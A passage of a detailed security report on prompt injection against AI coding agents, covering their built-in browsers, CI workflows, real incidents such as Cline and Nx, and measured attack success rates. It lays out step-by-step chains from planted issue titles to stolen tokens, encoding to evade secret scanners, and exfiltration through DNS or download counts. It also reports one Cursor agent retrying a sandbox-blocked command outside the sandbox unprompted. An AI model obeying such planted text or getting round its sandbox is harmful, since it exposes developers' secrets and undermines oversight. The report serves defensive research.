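AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called this "a very hard leak to patch" and said Vercel needed more time because it didn't yet know how to fix it. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak, but couldn't rule that out. The report describes the threat as a rogue agent, but an agent that follows injected instructions could do the same thing.

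In both cases, the filter checked only where the first request went, not what the recipient would do with it. Hugging Face recorded the request where an attacker could see its effect, and the approved server behind Vercel's filter sent its own request.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Several coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, the firm behind the Downloads folder attack, published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE.

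*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that ordinary browsers follow three rules: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other local files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and Forever found that each product broke one of these rules.

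| Product | What a malicious page could do | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files across the disk and send them out | Unpatched |
| VS Code | Read files across the disk and send them out | Unpatched |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk and send them out | Unclear |
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command after the user pressed Enter | Fixed on 1 October |
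| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |

The file theft began with a project that looked like an ordinary financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up according to the README, and the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. Clicking that link once was enough for the files to be stolen.

Codex didn't restrict which local files the page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to the project folder, but not the background scripts the page could start. The page navigated the disk using hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. On Forever's test machine, it collected login keys, .env files and npm access tokens, then sent them out.

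The assistant only offered a link to a page, and the page's code found and sent the secrets. A model that reliably refused to handle credentials would therefore not have prevented the theft.

Microsoft rejected Forever's report because a developer has to trust a project before opening it normally. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman replied that the trust prompt gives "zero protection", because everyone accepts it to make the tool usable. That slightly overstates the problem, since some developers do open unfamiliar projects in restricted mode. But Microsoft's argument is still weak, because VS Code tries to keep a local page inside its project folder even after the user has trusted the project. A page that reads the whole disk therefore bypasses Microsoft's own restriction.

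Anthropic gave the same reason for declining a report that Forever filed on 23 July. But it accepted a report from another firm, Noma Security, that *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as making the same claim one day later. Neither Forever nor Anthropic has said whether Claude Desktop now has a fix, so the headline count of two unpatched products could be too low.

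OpenAI never answered Forever's report of 27 July, but it told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew about the problem and was working on a solution. Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 (28 October) or Codex 0.166.0 (29 October).

The flaws in Cursor and Copilot could both lead to stolen secrets, though neither reads files directly. A false address could persuade a developer to type a GitHub password into an attacker's page. In Cursor, a web page could pass hidden instructions to the agent, which then asked the user to approve an installation command. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent retried it outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. A program running outside the sandbox can send out any data it can access. Whether the attack works depends on the model.

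### How many requests a key takes

Some of these channels carry very little data per request, but keys and passwords are short enough to send this way. CamoLeak, for example, sent one character per image, so a 100-character key would take 100 requests, which a browser can make while displaying a single answer.

A name lookup can carry much more. The DNS standard limits a full name to 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. If the attacker's domain is example.com, the domain and the dot in front of it use 12 characters. The remaining 241 have to include three more dots to keep each part within the limit, which leaves this much room for data:

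253 − 12 − 3 = 238 characters

DNS doesn't distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters, so the attacker would probably encode the key first. A simple encoding called base16 turns each character into two, which makes the key 200 characters long. That is still short enough to fit in one lookup.

Download counts are less efficient. MITRE's record doesn't describe a particular encoding, but a basic one could use a separate counter for each bit of the key. Six bits can represent any letter or number, so a 100-character key would need 600 counters. The agent would download a file for each 1 and skip each 0, making about 300 requests because, on average, about half the bits are 1s.

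Zenity's researcher notes that DNS can't carry much data, which hinders the theft of source code more than the theft of keys. With base16, one lookup carries up to 119 characters, so a file of 10,000 characters would take 85 lookups, and a large codebase would take many thousands. A company might notice that much traffic to an unfamiliar domain. But a key can fit in one lookup, which the company has little chance of noticing, so limiting the number of requests offers almost no protection for keys.

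### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access by default | Requests from everything inside the sandbox, if the block includes name lookups | Requests from editors, chat windows and browsers outside the sandbox | The agent can't install packages or look things up |
| List of approved destinations | Requests sent directly to an attacker's server | Data that an approved site records or passes on | Someone has to maintain the list |
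| No remote images | Leaks through images in the chat window | Every other channel | Answers can't include pictures from the web |
| Secrets kept out of the agent's reach | Theft of those secrets through any channel | Private code, and credentials that the work requires | More effort to set up each project |

Cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but also somewhat hindered the agents' legitimate work. The block has to cover every component that can make a request. Codex denies network access to sandboxed commands by default, but a page in its built-in browser could still send out a developer's files.

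Most developers need some network access, so they must approve at least a few destinations. Approving an entire domain is risky because attackers can open accounts on the sites developers need most, such as GitHub and public package registries. A stricter filter could allow only particular accounts or operations on a site. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions similarly checks which branch the agent is pushing to. Stricter rules would have blocked the Hugging Face leak, but they might not have stopped AIR's attack, in which the approved server itself made the harmful request.

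Developers and vendors can keep secrets away from the agent without finding every channel through which they could leak. After researchers found that a project's configuration file could be used to steal a developer's cloud credentials, Amazon restricted which environment variables Amazon Q passes to MCP servers and made the servers wait for the user's approval, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. Cornelißen advises developers to protect SSH keys with a passphrase and to keep tokens in a password manager instead of in plain files. A thief who copies a protected key still needs the passphrase to use it.

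An agent that publishes code or tests a cloud service still needs some credentials. Developers can limit the damage from a leak by giving it tokens that expire quickly and work for only one project. They can't restrict source code this way, because the agent has to read it in full. In its main demonstration, CamoLeak stole the description of a security flaw, which developers would not have kept in a password manager. For a company whose code is its most valuable secret, restricting how the agent can send data out matters more than protecting credentials.

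## Coding agents in automated build pipelines

Many teams also run coding agents on servers, in a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which is a set of automated jobs that build, test or review code when a repository changes. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow file in the repository lists the events that start a job and the steps to run on a temporary machine called a runner. Busy projects use agents in these pipelines to label new issues, review pull requests and answer questions.

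Running a coding agent in a build pipeline gives an attacker several advantages. On a public repository, a stranger may be able to start the agent by opening an issue. Nobody is there to answer approval prompts, so maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. The runner has none of a developer's personal files, but the job may hold a credential for the company's cloud account or a token that can change the project's code.

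### From an issue to a credential

Google's own repository for Gemini CLI had a workflow that sorted incoming issues. In early December 2025, Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, described how a stranger could have used it to steal Google's credentials. Daelman works for Aikido, which sells code-security tools. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue that reports a broken login button and also contains instructions for the agent.
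2. The workflow starts. Its job holds a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token.
3. The workflow copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt.
4. The model follows the planted instructions and calls a tool that edits issues, putting the API key and the GitHub token in the new text.
5. GitHub displays the edited issue, and the attacker reads the credentials there.

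The workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which prevents the shell from running it as a command. This doesn't help against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text. The workflow also limited the agent to printing text and to viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but the attack needed only the ability to edit an issue.

Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

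The damage from such an attack depends largely on the permissions of the job's GitHub token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which the workflow file can set. These four matter most:

| Permission | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `issues: write` | Post stolen data in a public issue |
| `contents: write` | Change the project's code, unless branch rules prevent it |
| `actions: write` | Start other workflows, which may hold more powerful credentials |
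| `id-token: write` | Request an identity token that a cloud provider may accept as a login |

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, May 2026) reported another way for an attacker to get from a public issue in Gemini CLI's repository to control of the whole project. An earlier step in the workflow had saved the GitHub token to a file on the runner, and injected text could make the agent read that file. Because the token had `actions: write` permission, the attacker could then start workflows with higher privileges.

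### Who can start the agent

Aikido found the same pattern in workflows built on other products, though some of those products have safer defaults. The GitHub actions (reusable, packaged workflow steps) for Claude Code and Codex normally run only when the person who triggered them has write access to the repository, but CyberScoop reports that users can override this requirement.

One Claude Code setting lets anyone trigger the agent. Daelman says an attacker could then almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow didn't put the issue's text in the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools. Codex was vulnerable only if users both let anyone trigger it and changed a separate setting that by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. GitHub's AI Inference action was at risk if users connected it to GitHub's MCP server.

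Aikido says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. That figure counts companies with risky workflows, but Aikido had confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows it found. Others could be exploited only by someone who was already a collaborator on the project.

A check on who triggers the agent can also fail. GMO Flatt Security found that one of the Claude Code action's two modes didn't verify that the triggering account belonged to a person, so an automated account could start the agent on text written by an outsider. The firm used Anthropic's own issue-sorting workflow as its example.

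According to The Hacker News (2026), many repositories had copied Anthropic's example workflow, along with the weakness. The workflow also published Claude's summary of each task on a public page, where an attacker could read stolen data. Someone who could edit issues could also wait for a trusted user's issue to start the workflow, then change the text before Claude read it. Version 1.0.94 of the action fixed the flaw. A similar issue-sorting agent had already given attackers access to Cline.

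### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026), published on 15 April, describes attacks on three agents. The attacks used GitHub both to deliver the instructions and to collect the stolen credentials. Guan found the first flaw alone and worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University on the others.

The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title into Claude's prompt and didn't limit Claude's tools. A malicious title made Claude list the environment variables of running programs, which included an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. The action then posted them in a comment as a "security finding". The attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the comment, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026).

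In the second attack, the attacker used comments on an issue to make Google's Gemini CLI action publish its own API key. The attacker added a fake section of "trusted" content, which overrode the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

The third target, GitHub's Copilot agent, was better protected. A maintainer had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, but the instructions sat in a hidden comment, as in CamoLeak. Guan got past three protections outside the model:

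- GitHub removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's shell commands. Other Copilot processes on the same machine still had them, and a shell command could read those processes' variables.
- A scanner checked the agent's commits for text that looked like an access token. Encoding the stolen data hid the tokens from it.
- A firewall blocked most outside destinations but allowed GitHub. Copilot put the encoded data, which included four credentials, in a pull request, where the attacker could download it.

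Anthropic paid Guan $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic gave its flaw a severity score of 9.4. It blocked the one command used to list the variables, but Guan points out that other commands can read the same data. Google added more warnings to the agent's prompt, but according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the attack, then reopened it and called the exposure a known architectural limitation.

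None of the companies had issued a CVE or public advisory by the time Guan published. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that people using older versions therefore didn't know about the risk. An advisory is especially important because teams often pin an action to a specific version for safety.

### Repeated fixes in Claude Code

Anthropic later removed sensitive variables from the environment of Claude's shell commands, but only there. Microsoft (2026) reported on 5 June that Claude's file-reading tool could still open a Linux file containing a process's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft had begun the research after noticing injection attempts in public repositories.

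Elad Meged of Novee Security found three more flaws, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) summarises the work, which Meged presented in full at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

1. Claude Code put each shell command through 23 security checks. According to Adversa AI, it first removed any text in single quotation marks, so a Git option that named a program to run looked empty. Git received the whole option and ran the attacker's program.
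2. Anthropic took away the agent's access to the shell. Meged then stole secrets through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically.
3. After the next fix, Meged sent data out through Hugging Face's download counts, the flaw known as CVE-2026-54316.

Anthropic has fixed all three flaws, but such bugs seem plentiful. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that RyotaK alone has found about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

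### The same trust problem in Gemini CLI and Codex

Meged describes a failure that recurred in all three vendors' agents, in which one part of the system marks something as safe and a later part gives it more power than that decision justified.

Gemini CLI didn't enforce its workflow's list of permitted tools. It also removed secrets from the agent's commands but left them in the parent process, where a command could read them, much as in the Copilot attack. Google scored the finding 10.0. The score and the unenforced list suggest that this overlaps with the flaw Lisichkin had reported in May. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, says Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended.

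OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. During the first run, injected text could make the agent write an AGENTS.md file. The second run had more privileges and loaded that file as standing instructions. OpenAI split the runs into isolated jobs and now documents AGENTS.md as a possible source of untrusted text. Other organisations that run an agent twice in one folder may still be vulnerable.

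### From a Gemini CLI issue to a Google Cloud project

*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 17 August 2026) described a third attack on Gemini CLI's issue-sorting workflow, this one reaching Google Cloud. The workflow logged in using Workload Identity Federation, which exchanges an identity token from GitHub for temporary Google credentials and is normally safer than storing a permanent key. But the login step left a file on the runner containing what an attacker would need to obtain those credentials while the job was running.

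Lisichkin first tried to steal the file using only the tools the workflow appeared to allow, which could read files and print text. GitHub masks known secrets in its logs, so Lisichkin injected instructions to print the token in groups of four characters. The model stopped after printing about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters.

During these tests, the agent ran a Python command that the workflow should have forbidden. Google had renamed the setting that lists the permitted tools, but the workflow still used the old name, which Gemini CLI 0.46.0 ignored without an error. Because the workflow also approved all tool calls automatically, the agent could use every tool without restriction. Google's fix for the earlier flaw, the one scored 10.0, enforced the list only under its new name.

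The attacker could now have the agent run a command that sent out the whole file. The command then waited five minutes to keep the job running, because GitHub stops accepting the token when the job ends. With the file, the attacker could log in to Google Cloud as the workflow's service account, an identity that software uses.

Google's official setup script had given that account, which should have had little power, permission to impersonate any other service account in the same cloud project. One of those had the Editor role, which allows changes to most of a project's resources. A stranger's issue could therefore have led to control of almost the entire project.

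Lisichkin tested the chain on a copy of the workflow and relaxed the agent's instructions so that it would reliably attempt the command. The test shows that the configuration was unsafe, but not how often an attack on Google's real workflow would have worked. Lisichkin argues that a determined attacker could practise on a private copy until an injection succeeded. That seems plausible, since the workflow was public and failed attempts on a copy would alert nobody.

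Google received the report on 11 June and had made its main fixes by 17 June. It tightened the tool restrictions, hid the credential file from Gemini and limited the service account's power to impersonate others. It also said that the affected project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, so the damage would have been limited.

Other organisations may have used the same script for projects with more valuable contents. Correcting the script protects anyone who runs it from now on but doesn't revoke permissions that an older version granted, so those organisations need to check their service accounts themselves.

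### Vendor defaults and users' mistakes

| Finding | Where the unsafe configuration came from | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, Gemini CLI | Google's own workflow | Fixed within four days |
| PromptPwnd, Claude Code and Codex | Users who turned off the check for write access | The check is on by default |
| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review | Unrestricted tools in Anthropic's action, combined with users who ran it on strangers' pull requests | Blocked one command; said the action is only for trusted pull requests |
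| Comment and Control, Copilot | GitHub's own runtime | Called it a known architectural limitation |
| Outsiders triggering Claude Code | A missing check in Anthropic's action, and an example workflow that users copied | Fixed in version 1.0.94 |
| Novee's findings | Workflows that the vendors wrote for their own repositories | All three vendors made changes |
| Pillar's Google Cloud finding | Google's workflow and setup script | Fixed; said the affected project was a sandbox |

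Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code Security Review "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors. GitHub also withholds secrets by default from pull requests that come from a fork, which is a contributor's own copy of the repository. To expose secrets to a stranger's pull request, a user normally has to choose a different trigger, such as `pull_request_target`. Users therefore share the blame for some of these leaks. But strangers' pull requests are the ones that most need a security review, so Anthropic should have expected people to use the tool on them.

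Meged argues that vendors couldn't blame users for Novee's findings, because the attacks worked on the vendors' own repositories with default configurations. "Default" is slightly misleading, because Claude Code's action blocks outsiders unless a workflow allows them or the access check fails. Novee was therefore presumably attacking the workflow Anthropic had published, not the action's built-in settings. Meged's argument still applies to users, who often start by copying such a workflow. If Anthropic and Google couldn't configure their own agents safely, most other teams probably won't do better by reading the documentation.

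### Which defences remove the problem

A job can't leak a credential that it doesn't have. The most reliable defence is therefore to keep secrets and write permissions out of any job that reads outsiders' text. For an agent that labels issues, a team could divide the work like this:

1. One job runs the agent on the issue with a read-only token and no cloud credentials. It produces only a list of suggested labels.
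2. A separate job has permission to edit issues but doesn't run a model. It compares each suggestion with a fixed list and applies those that match.

An injection can still make the agent choose the wrong label, but it can't change the project's code. The first job could also still leak the key that the agent uses to access its model. A proxy outside the job could keep the key out of the job by adding it to each request, as Anthropic's cloud sessions do with GitHub tokens.

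The two jobs must not share anything that the second one trusts. OpenAI's two runs of Codex shared a folder, and jobs can also share a cache, where GitHub Actions stores files such as downloaded libraries for later use. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack that started with an injected issue in the workflow that labels Codex's issues. Worty and Madder escaped the agent's sandbox through a debugging connection and read secrets from another process's memory. They then used cache poisoning, which plants altered files in a cache for a later job to use, to work towards a backdoor in the Codex package on npm. The release job can be at risk even if it never reads the malicious issue. Worty and Madder's company, Depi, sells supply-chain security.

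Read-only access also needs limits. *GitLost and the Agentic Workflow Injection Threat* (2026) describes an attack that Noma Security published in July, in which one public issue made an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows leak data from a private repository. An agent that replies publicly to strangers should have access only to public data.

Other defences make an attack harder without removing what the attacker wants:

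- Warnings in the prompt and blocks on single commands leave the agent's other abilities in place.
- Secret scanners and log masking can miss a token that the agent has encoded or split up.
- A maintainer who approves a run may not notice hidden text, and someone may edit the issue afterwards.
- Restricting a token to certain network addresses, which Aikido recommends, makes it less useful once stolen but doesn't stop the agent from misusing it during the job.

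According to The Hacker News, version 7 of GitHub's checkout action, which copies a repository's code to the runner, refuses by default to fetch code from forks in certain privileged workflows. This helps prevent a stranger's code from running with access to a project's secrets. An agent in the same workflow can still read the stranger's pull request title, which was enough for the attack on Claude Code Security Review.

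A short list of permitted tools can give more protection, provided the harness enforces it and none of the tools can publish data. Guan recommends choosing the tools based on what the task requires. An agent that fixes bugs, however, has to read the bug report, run the project's tests and propose new code, so a team can't limit its output to a list of labels. The team can still run the agent without deployment credentials, let it write only to a separate branch, and have a person review the change before any privileged job uses it.

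## Attacks that reached real users

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far on their own machines or on private copies of a company's project. Johann Rehberger's name-lookup leak in Amazon Q, for example, exposed nobody else's data. Attacks on people who hadn't agreed to a test are much rarer. Some of these involved indirect prompt injection, while in others an intruder who already had access gave an agent instructions directly. Press reports often describe both kinds as AI agents being hijacked.

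### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code that contained an attacker's prompt. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker had added code that started Amazon Q's command-line agent and told it to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the break-in to the extension's automated build service, whose configuration included a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next automatic release included it. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July.

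The attacker gave the news site 404 Media a different explanation, claiming to have received administrator access through a pull request from a new account. But CyberInsider reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury found no trace of that pull request in GitHub's event logs.

AWS found that the code reached customers but couldn't run because of a syntax error. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* notes that the code called Amazon Q's agent with an incorrect command. The prompt therefore probably never reached a model, so we can't tell from this incident whether the model would have followed it.

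AWS said "no customer resources were impacted". It withdrew version 1.84.0, released 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old version, including any copies built from it. In its bulletin on CVE-2025-8217, AWS didn't say how many people had installed the affected version. It first acknowledged the incident on 23 July, after 404 Media had reported it. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker had contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

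This was a supply-chain compromise whose payload was a prompt. The attacker altered software that customers trusted, and that software would have passed the prompt to the agent. An ordinary deletion script in the same place could have done the same damage.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new GitHub issues. *Clinejection*, by the researcher Adnan Khan, explained how anyone with a GitHub account could have used this workflow to take over Cline's releases. Opening an issue started the workflow, which copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude had permission to run shell commands.

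The job itself held little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could read the code and edit issues, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key. The valuable credentials belonged to a separate workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night. The two workflows shared a cache, so an attacker could get from one to the other:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells Claude to install a helper package before continuing.
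2. Claude installs the package, which appears to come from Cline's own repository but actually comes from the attacker's fork. The installer automatically runs a script included in the package.
3. The script fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the legitimate entries to make room.
4. The script stores altered copies of Cline's libraries under the names that the nightly workflow looks for.
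5. The nightly workflow loads those copies, and the attacker's code runs in a job that holds Cline's publishing tokens.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the planted title in every attempt on Khan's copy of the repository. It only requested the installation and never read the package's contents, so it had no chance to reject the harmful script.

Cline's use of separate tokens for the nightly version didn't protect the main product. VS Code's marketplace and the alternative marketplace OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and on npm the nightly and main versions of Cline's command-line tool were the same package.

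Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

### The attack on Cline

By then, someone else had tried the attack. Khan had tested it on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker probably found the attack there. On 28 January, an account called glthub-actions (with an "l" in place of the first "i") opened an issue on Cline's real repository with a title much like Khan's. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue was later deleted, but Bargury recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub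 activity.

Khan also noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published.

On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan warned the company, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens. But Cline admitted in its *Postmortem* (2026) that staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked a page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

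On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but the package had a new script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the version roughly eight hours later. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, which sells supply-chain security, had flagged the release within 14 minutes, partly because it hadn't come from Cline's automated pipeline.

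Cline called the added software, OpenClaw, benign, but Likhith considers it dangerous because it can run commands, read the whole disk and keep running after the user removes Cline. The attacker would still have needed a way to control it. OpenClaw's control server accepts connections only from the user's own machine, and the serious flaw Likhith cites affected versions older than the one the script installed. Users were still lucky, because whoever held the token could have installed any software.

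The evidence that prompt injection led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. The planted issue, the failed nightly releases and the anonymous email all fit Khan's attack, and so does their order. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the injection flaw.

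Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. That is plausible, because the same account had recently probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, and OpenClaw isn't malware. But the attack wasn't an authorised test, because neither Cline nor the people who downloaded the package had agreed to it.

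### Malware that gave agents orders

The attack on Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects, also began with a malicious title on GitHub, but no model had to read it. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* (2025) that the attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request, and a workflow ran them directly. This gave the attacker a GitHub token, which they used to get the project's npm publishing token. On 26 August 2025, the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours.

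The packages searched each developer's machine for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. They also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If they found one, they ran it with its permission checks turned off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

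The coding agents contributed little to the Nx attack. Only about half of the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini CLI's restriction to its workspace blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Overall, the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the attack as a whole.

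The attacker rewrote the prompt at least twice. One version described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, meaning someone hired to look for security flaws, and Wiz links that phrase to refusals. In its article on malware that invokes AI, Wiz argues that the attacker would have done better to write and test an ordinary search script in advance. Wiz says the attacker may have used AI to avoid detection, but suspects the main attraction was novelty.

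The malware was already running with the developer's privileges and passed its prompt to the agent the same way a developer would, so none of this was indirect prompt injection. A model that perfectly ignored instructions planted in documents could still have complied. Refusing harmful requests helped somewhat, as did limiting which files the agent could read.

Attackers continued to compromise packages in 2026. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* traces a chain of these attacks by the group TeamPCP up to 5 June, and reports that access tokens stolen in May reappeared weeks later in intrusions by what seem to be different groups. A coding agent's configuration files are an obvious target for malware in these packages because they can contain API keys and login tokens. Stealing those files isn't prompt injection either, since the malware can copy them without starting the agent.

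The largest theft of 2026 involving an AI tool also began with compromised machines. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that attackers infected a Binance engineer's computer with malware through a coding test for a fake job. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they emptied the cryptocurrency exchange's wallets. Constantin mentions no planted text, so the article gives no reason to count the theft as prompt injection.

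### Why there are so few confirmed cases

Two events described earlier come closer to indirect injection in real use: the AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder, and Tenet's Sentry test. Tenet controlled the code the agents ran, but the test did reach real users if the organisations hadn't agreed to take part.

| Event | Real users affected | Did an outsider's text steer an agent? |
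|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | People who installed version 1.84.0, apparently without damage | No; altered software contained the prompt, and its command failed |
| Nx, August 2025 | More than 1,700 users | No; malware gave the agents their orders |
| Cline, January and February 2026 | Cline, and users behind about 4,000 downloads | Very probably, when the attacker stole the npm token |
| Tenet's Sentry test, June 2026 | Possibly more than 100 organisations | Yes, according to Tenet |
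| AGENTS.md in Downloads, reported October 2026 | One Forever customer | Yes, but Forever blocked the installation |
| Binance, October 2026 | Binance, which promised to cover customers' losses | Not according to the published account |

Other cases probably exist, and Microsoft has seen injection attempts in public repositories. On the public evidence so far, at least one outsider has probably used prompt injection to reach the users of a popular product, but nobody has shown that such attacks are common. These few cases can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed.

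Attackers may have easier options than prompt injection. The Nx attacker needed only a badly written workflow, and the Binance attackers used a fake job interview. Neither method depended on a model following planted text.

Prompt injection is probably under-reported. In Cline's case, the attacker hid the planted title within minutes, and investigators recovered it only because an independent archive had recorded it. No such archive exists for a web page that an agent read on a private laptop. The agent also acts through the developer's account, so its commands can look like the developer's own in a security log.

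Victims can miss even visible attacks. The Nx malware posted its stolen data publicly on GitHub, yet when Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, the vast majority said they hadn't known about it. An agent hijacked by prompt injection that quietly sent one key to an attacker would be much harder to notice. If someone used the key months later, the company would have little reason to suspect an instruction hidden in a README.

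The Cline attack is unusually well documented because it happened in a public build pipeline, where outsiders could inspect the workflow, the issue and the failed releases. Attacks on individual developers leave far fewer public traces, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

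## Measured success rates of injection against coding agents

Real attacks are too poorly documented to show how often prompt injection works, so the available rates come from experiments. These rates range from zero to 98%. Differences between the agents account for part of that spread, but much of it comes from how researchers set up the tests and counted the results.

### What the rate depends on

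The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Measured success rates depend partly on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, scored the same runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when measured by automatic checks.

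The number of attempts matters even more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been higher:

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.38, or 38%

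1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99, or 99%

The gap suggests that injections almost always failed in some test scenarios but succeeded within a few attempts in others. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk from one planted sentence, while the rate for 100 attempts is more relevant to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a project.

Permission settings also affect success rates. In Trajectory Labs' test, automated review cut the success rate against Codex by more than two-thirds. Researchers usually turn approval prompts off because nobody could answer them across thousands of runs, so their figures apply best to developers who have done the same.

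### AIShellJack

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, published one of the first large tests of commercial coding agents in September 2025. Their framework, AIShellJack, put injected text in rules files and recorded which commands Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran. Each test had the same steps:

1. The framework added an attack to a rules file from a popular public collection.
2. It opened a matching open-source project in the editor, together with the poisoned file.
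3. It asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules.
4. It logged the agent's commands for up to three minutes and compared them with the command the attacker wanted.

The 314 attack payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The researchers took the commands from Atomic Red Team, a library for testing security software, and removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from their descriptions. The injected text described a task in neutral technical language, so the agent had to work out the command itself. Both editors could run any command without asking for approval.

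With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the success rate on the five projects ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. The researchers ran each test once.

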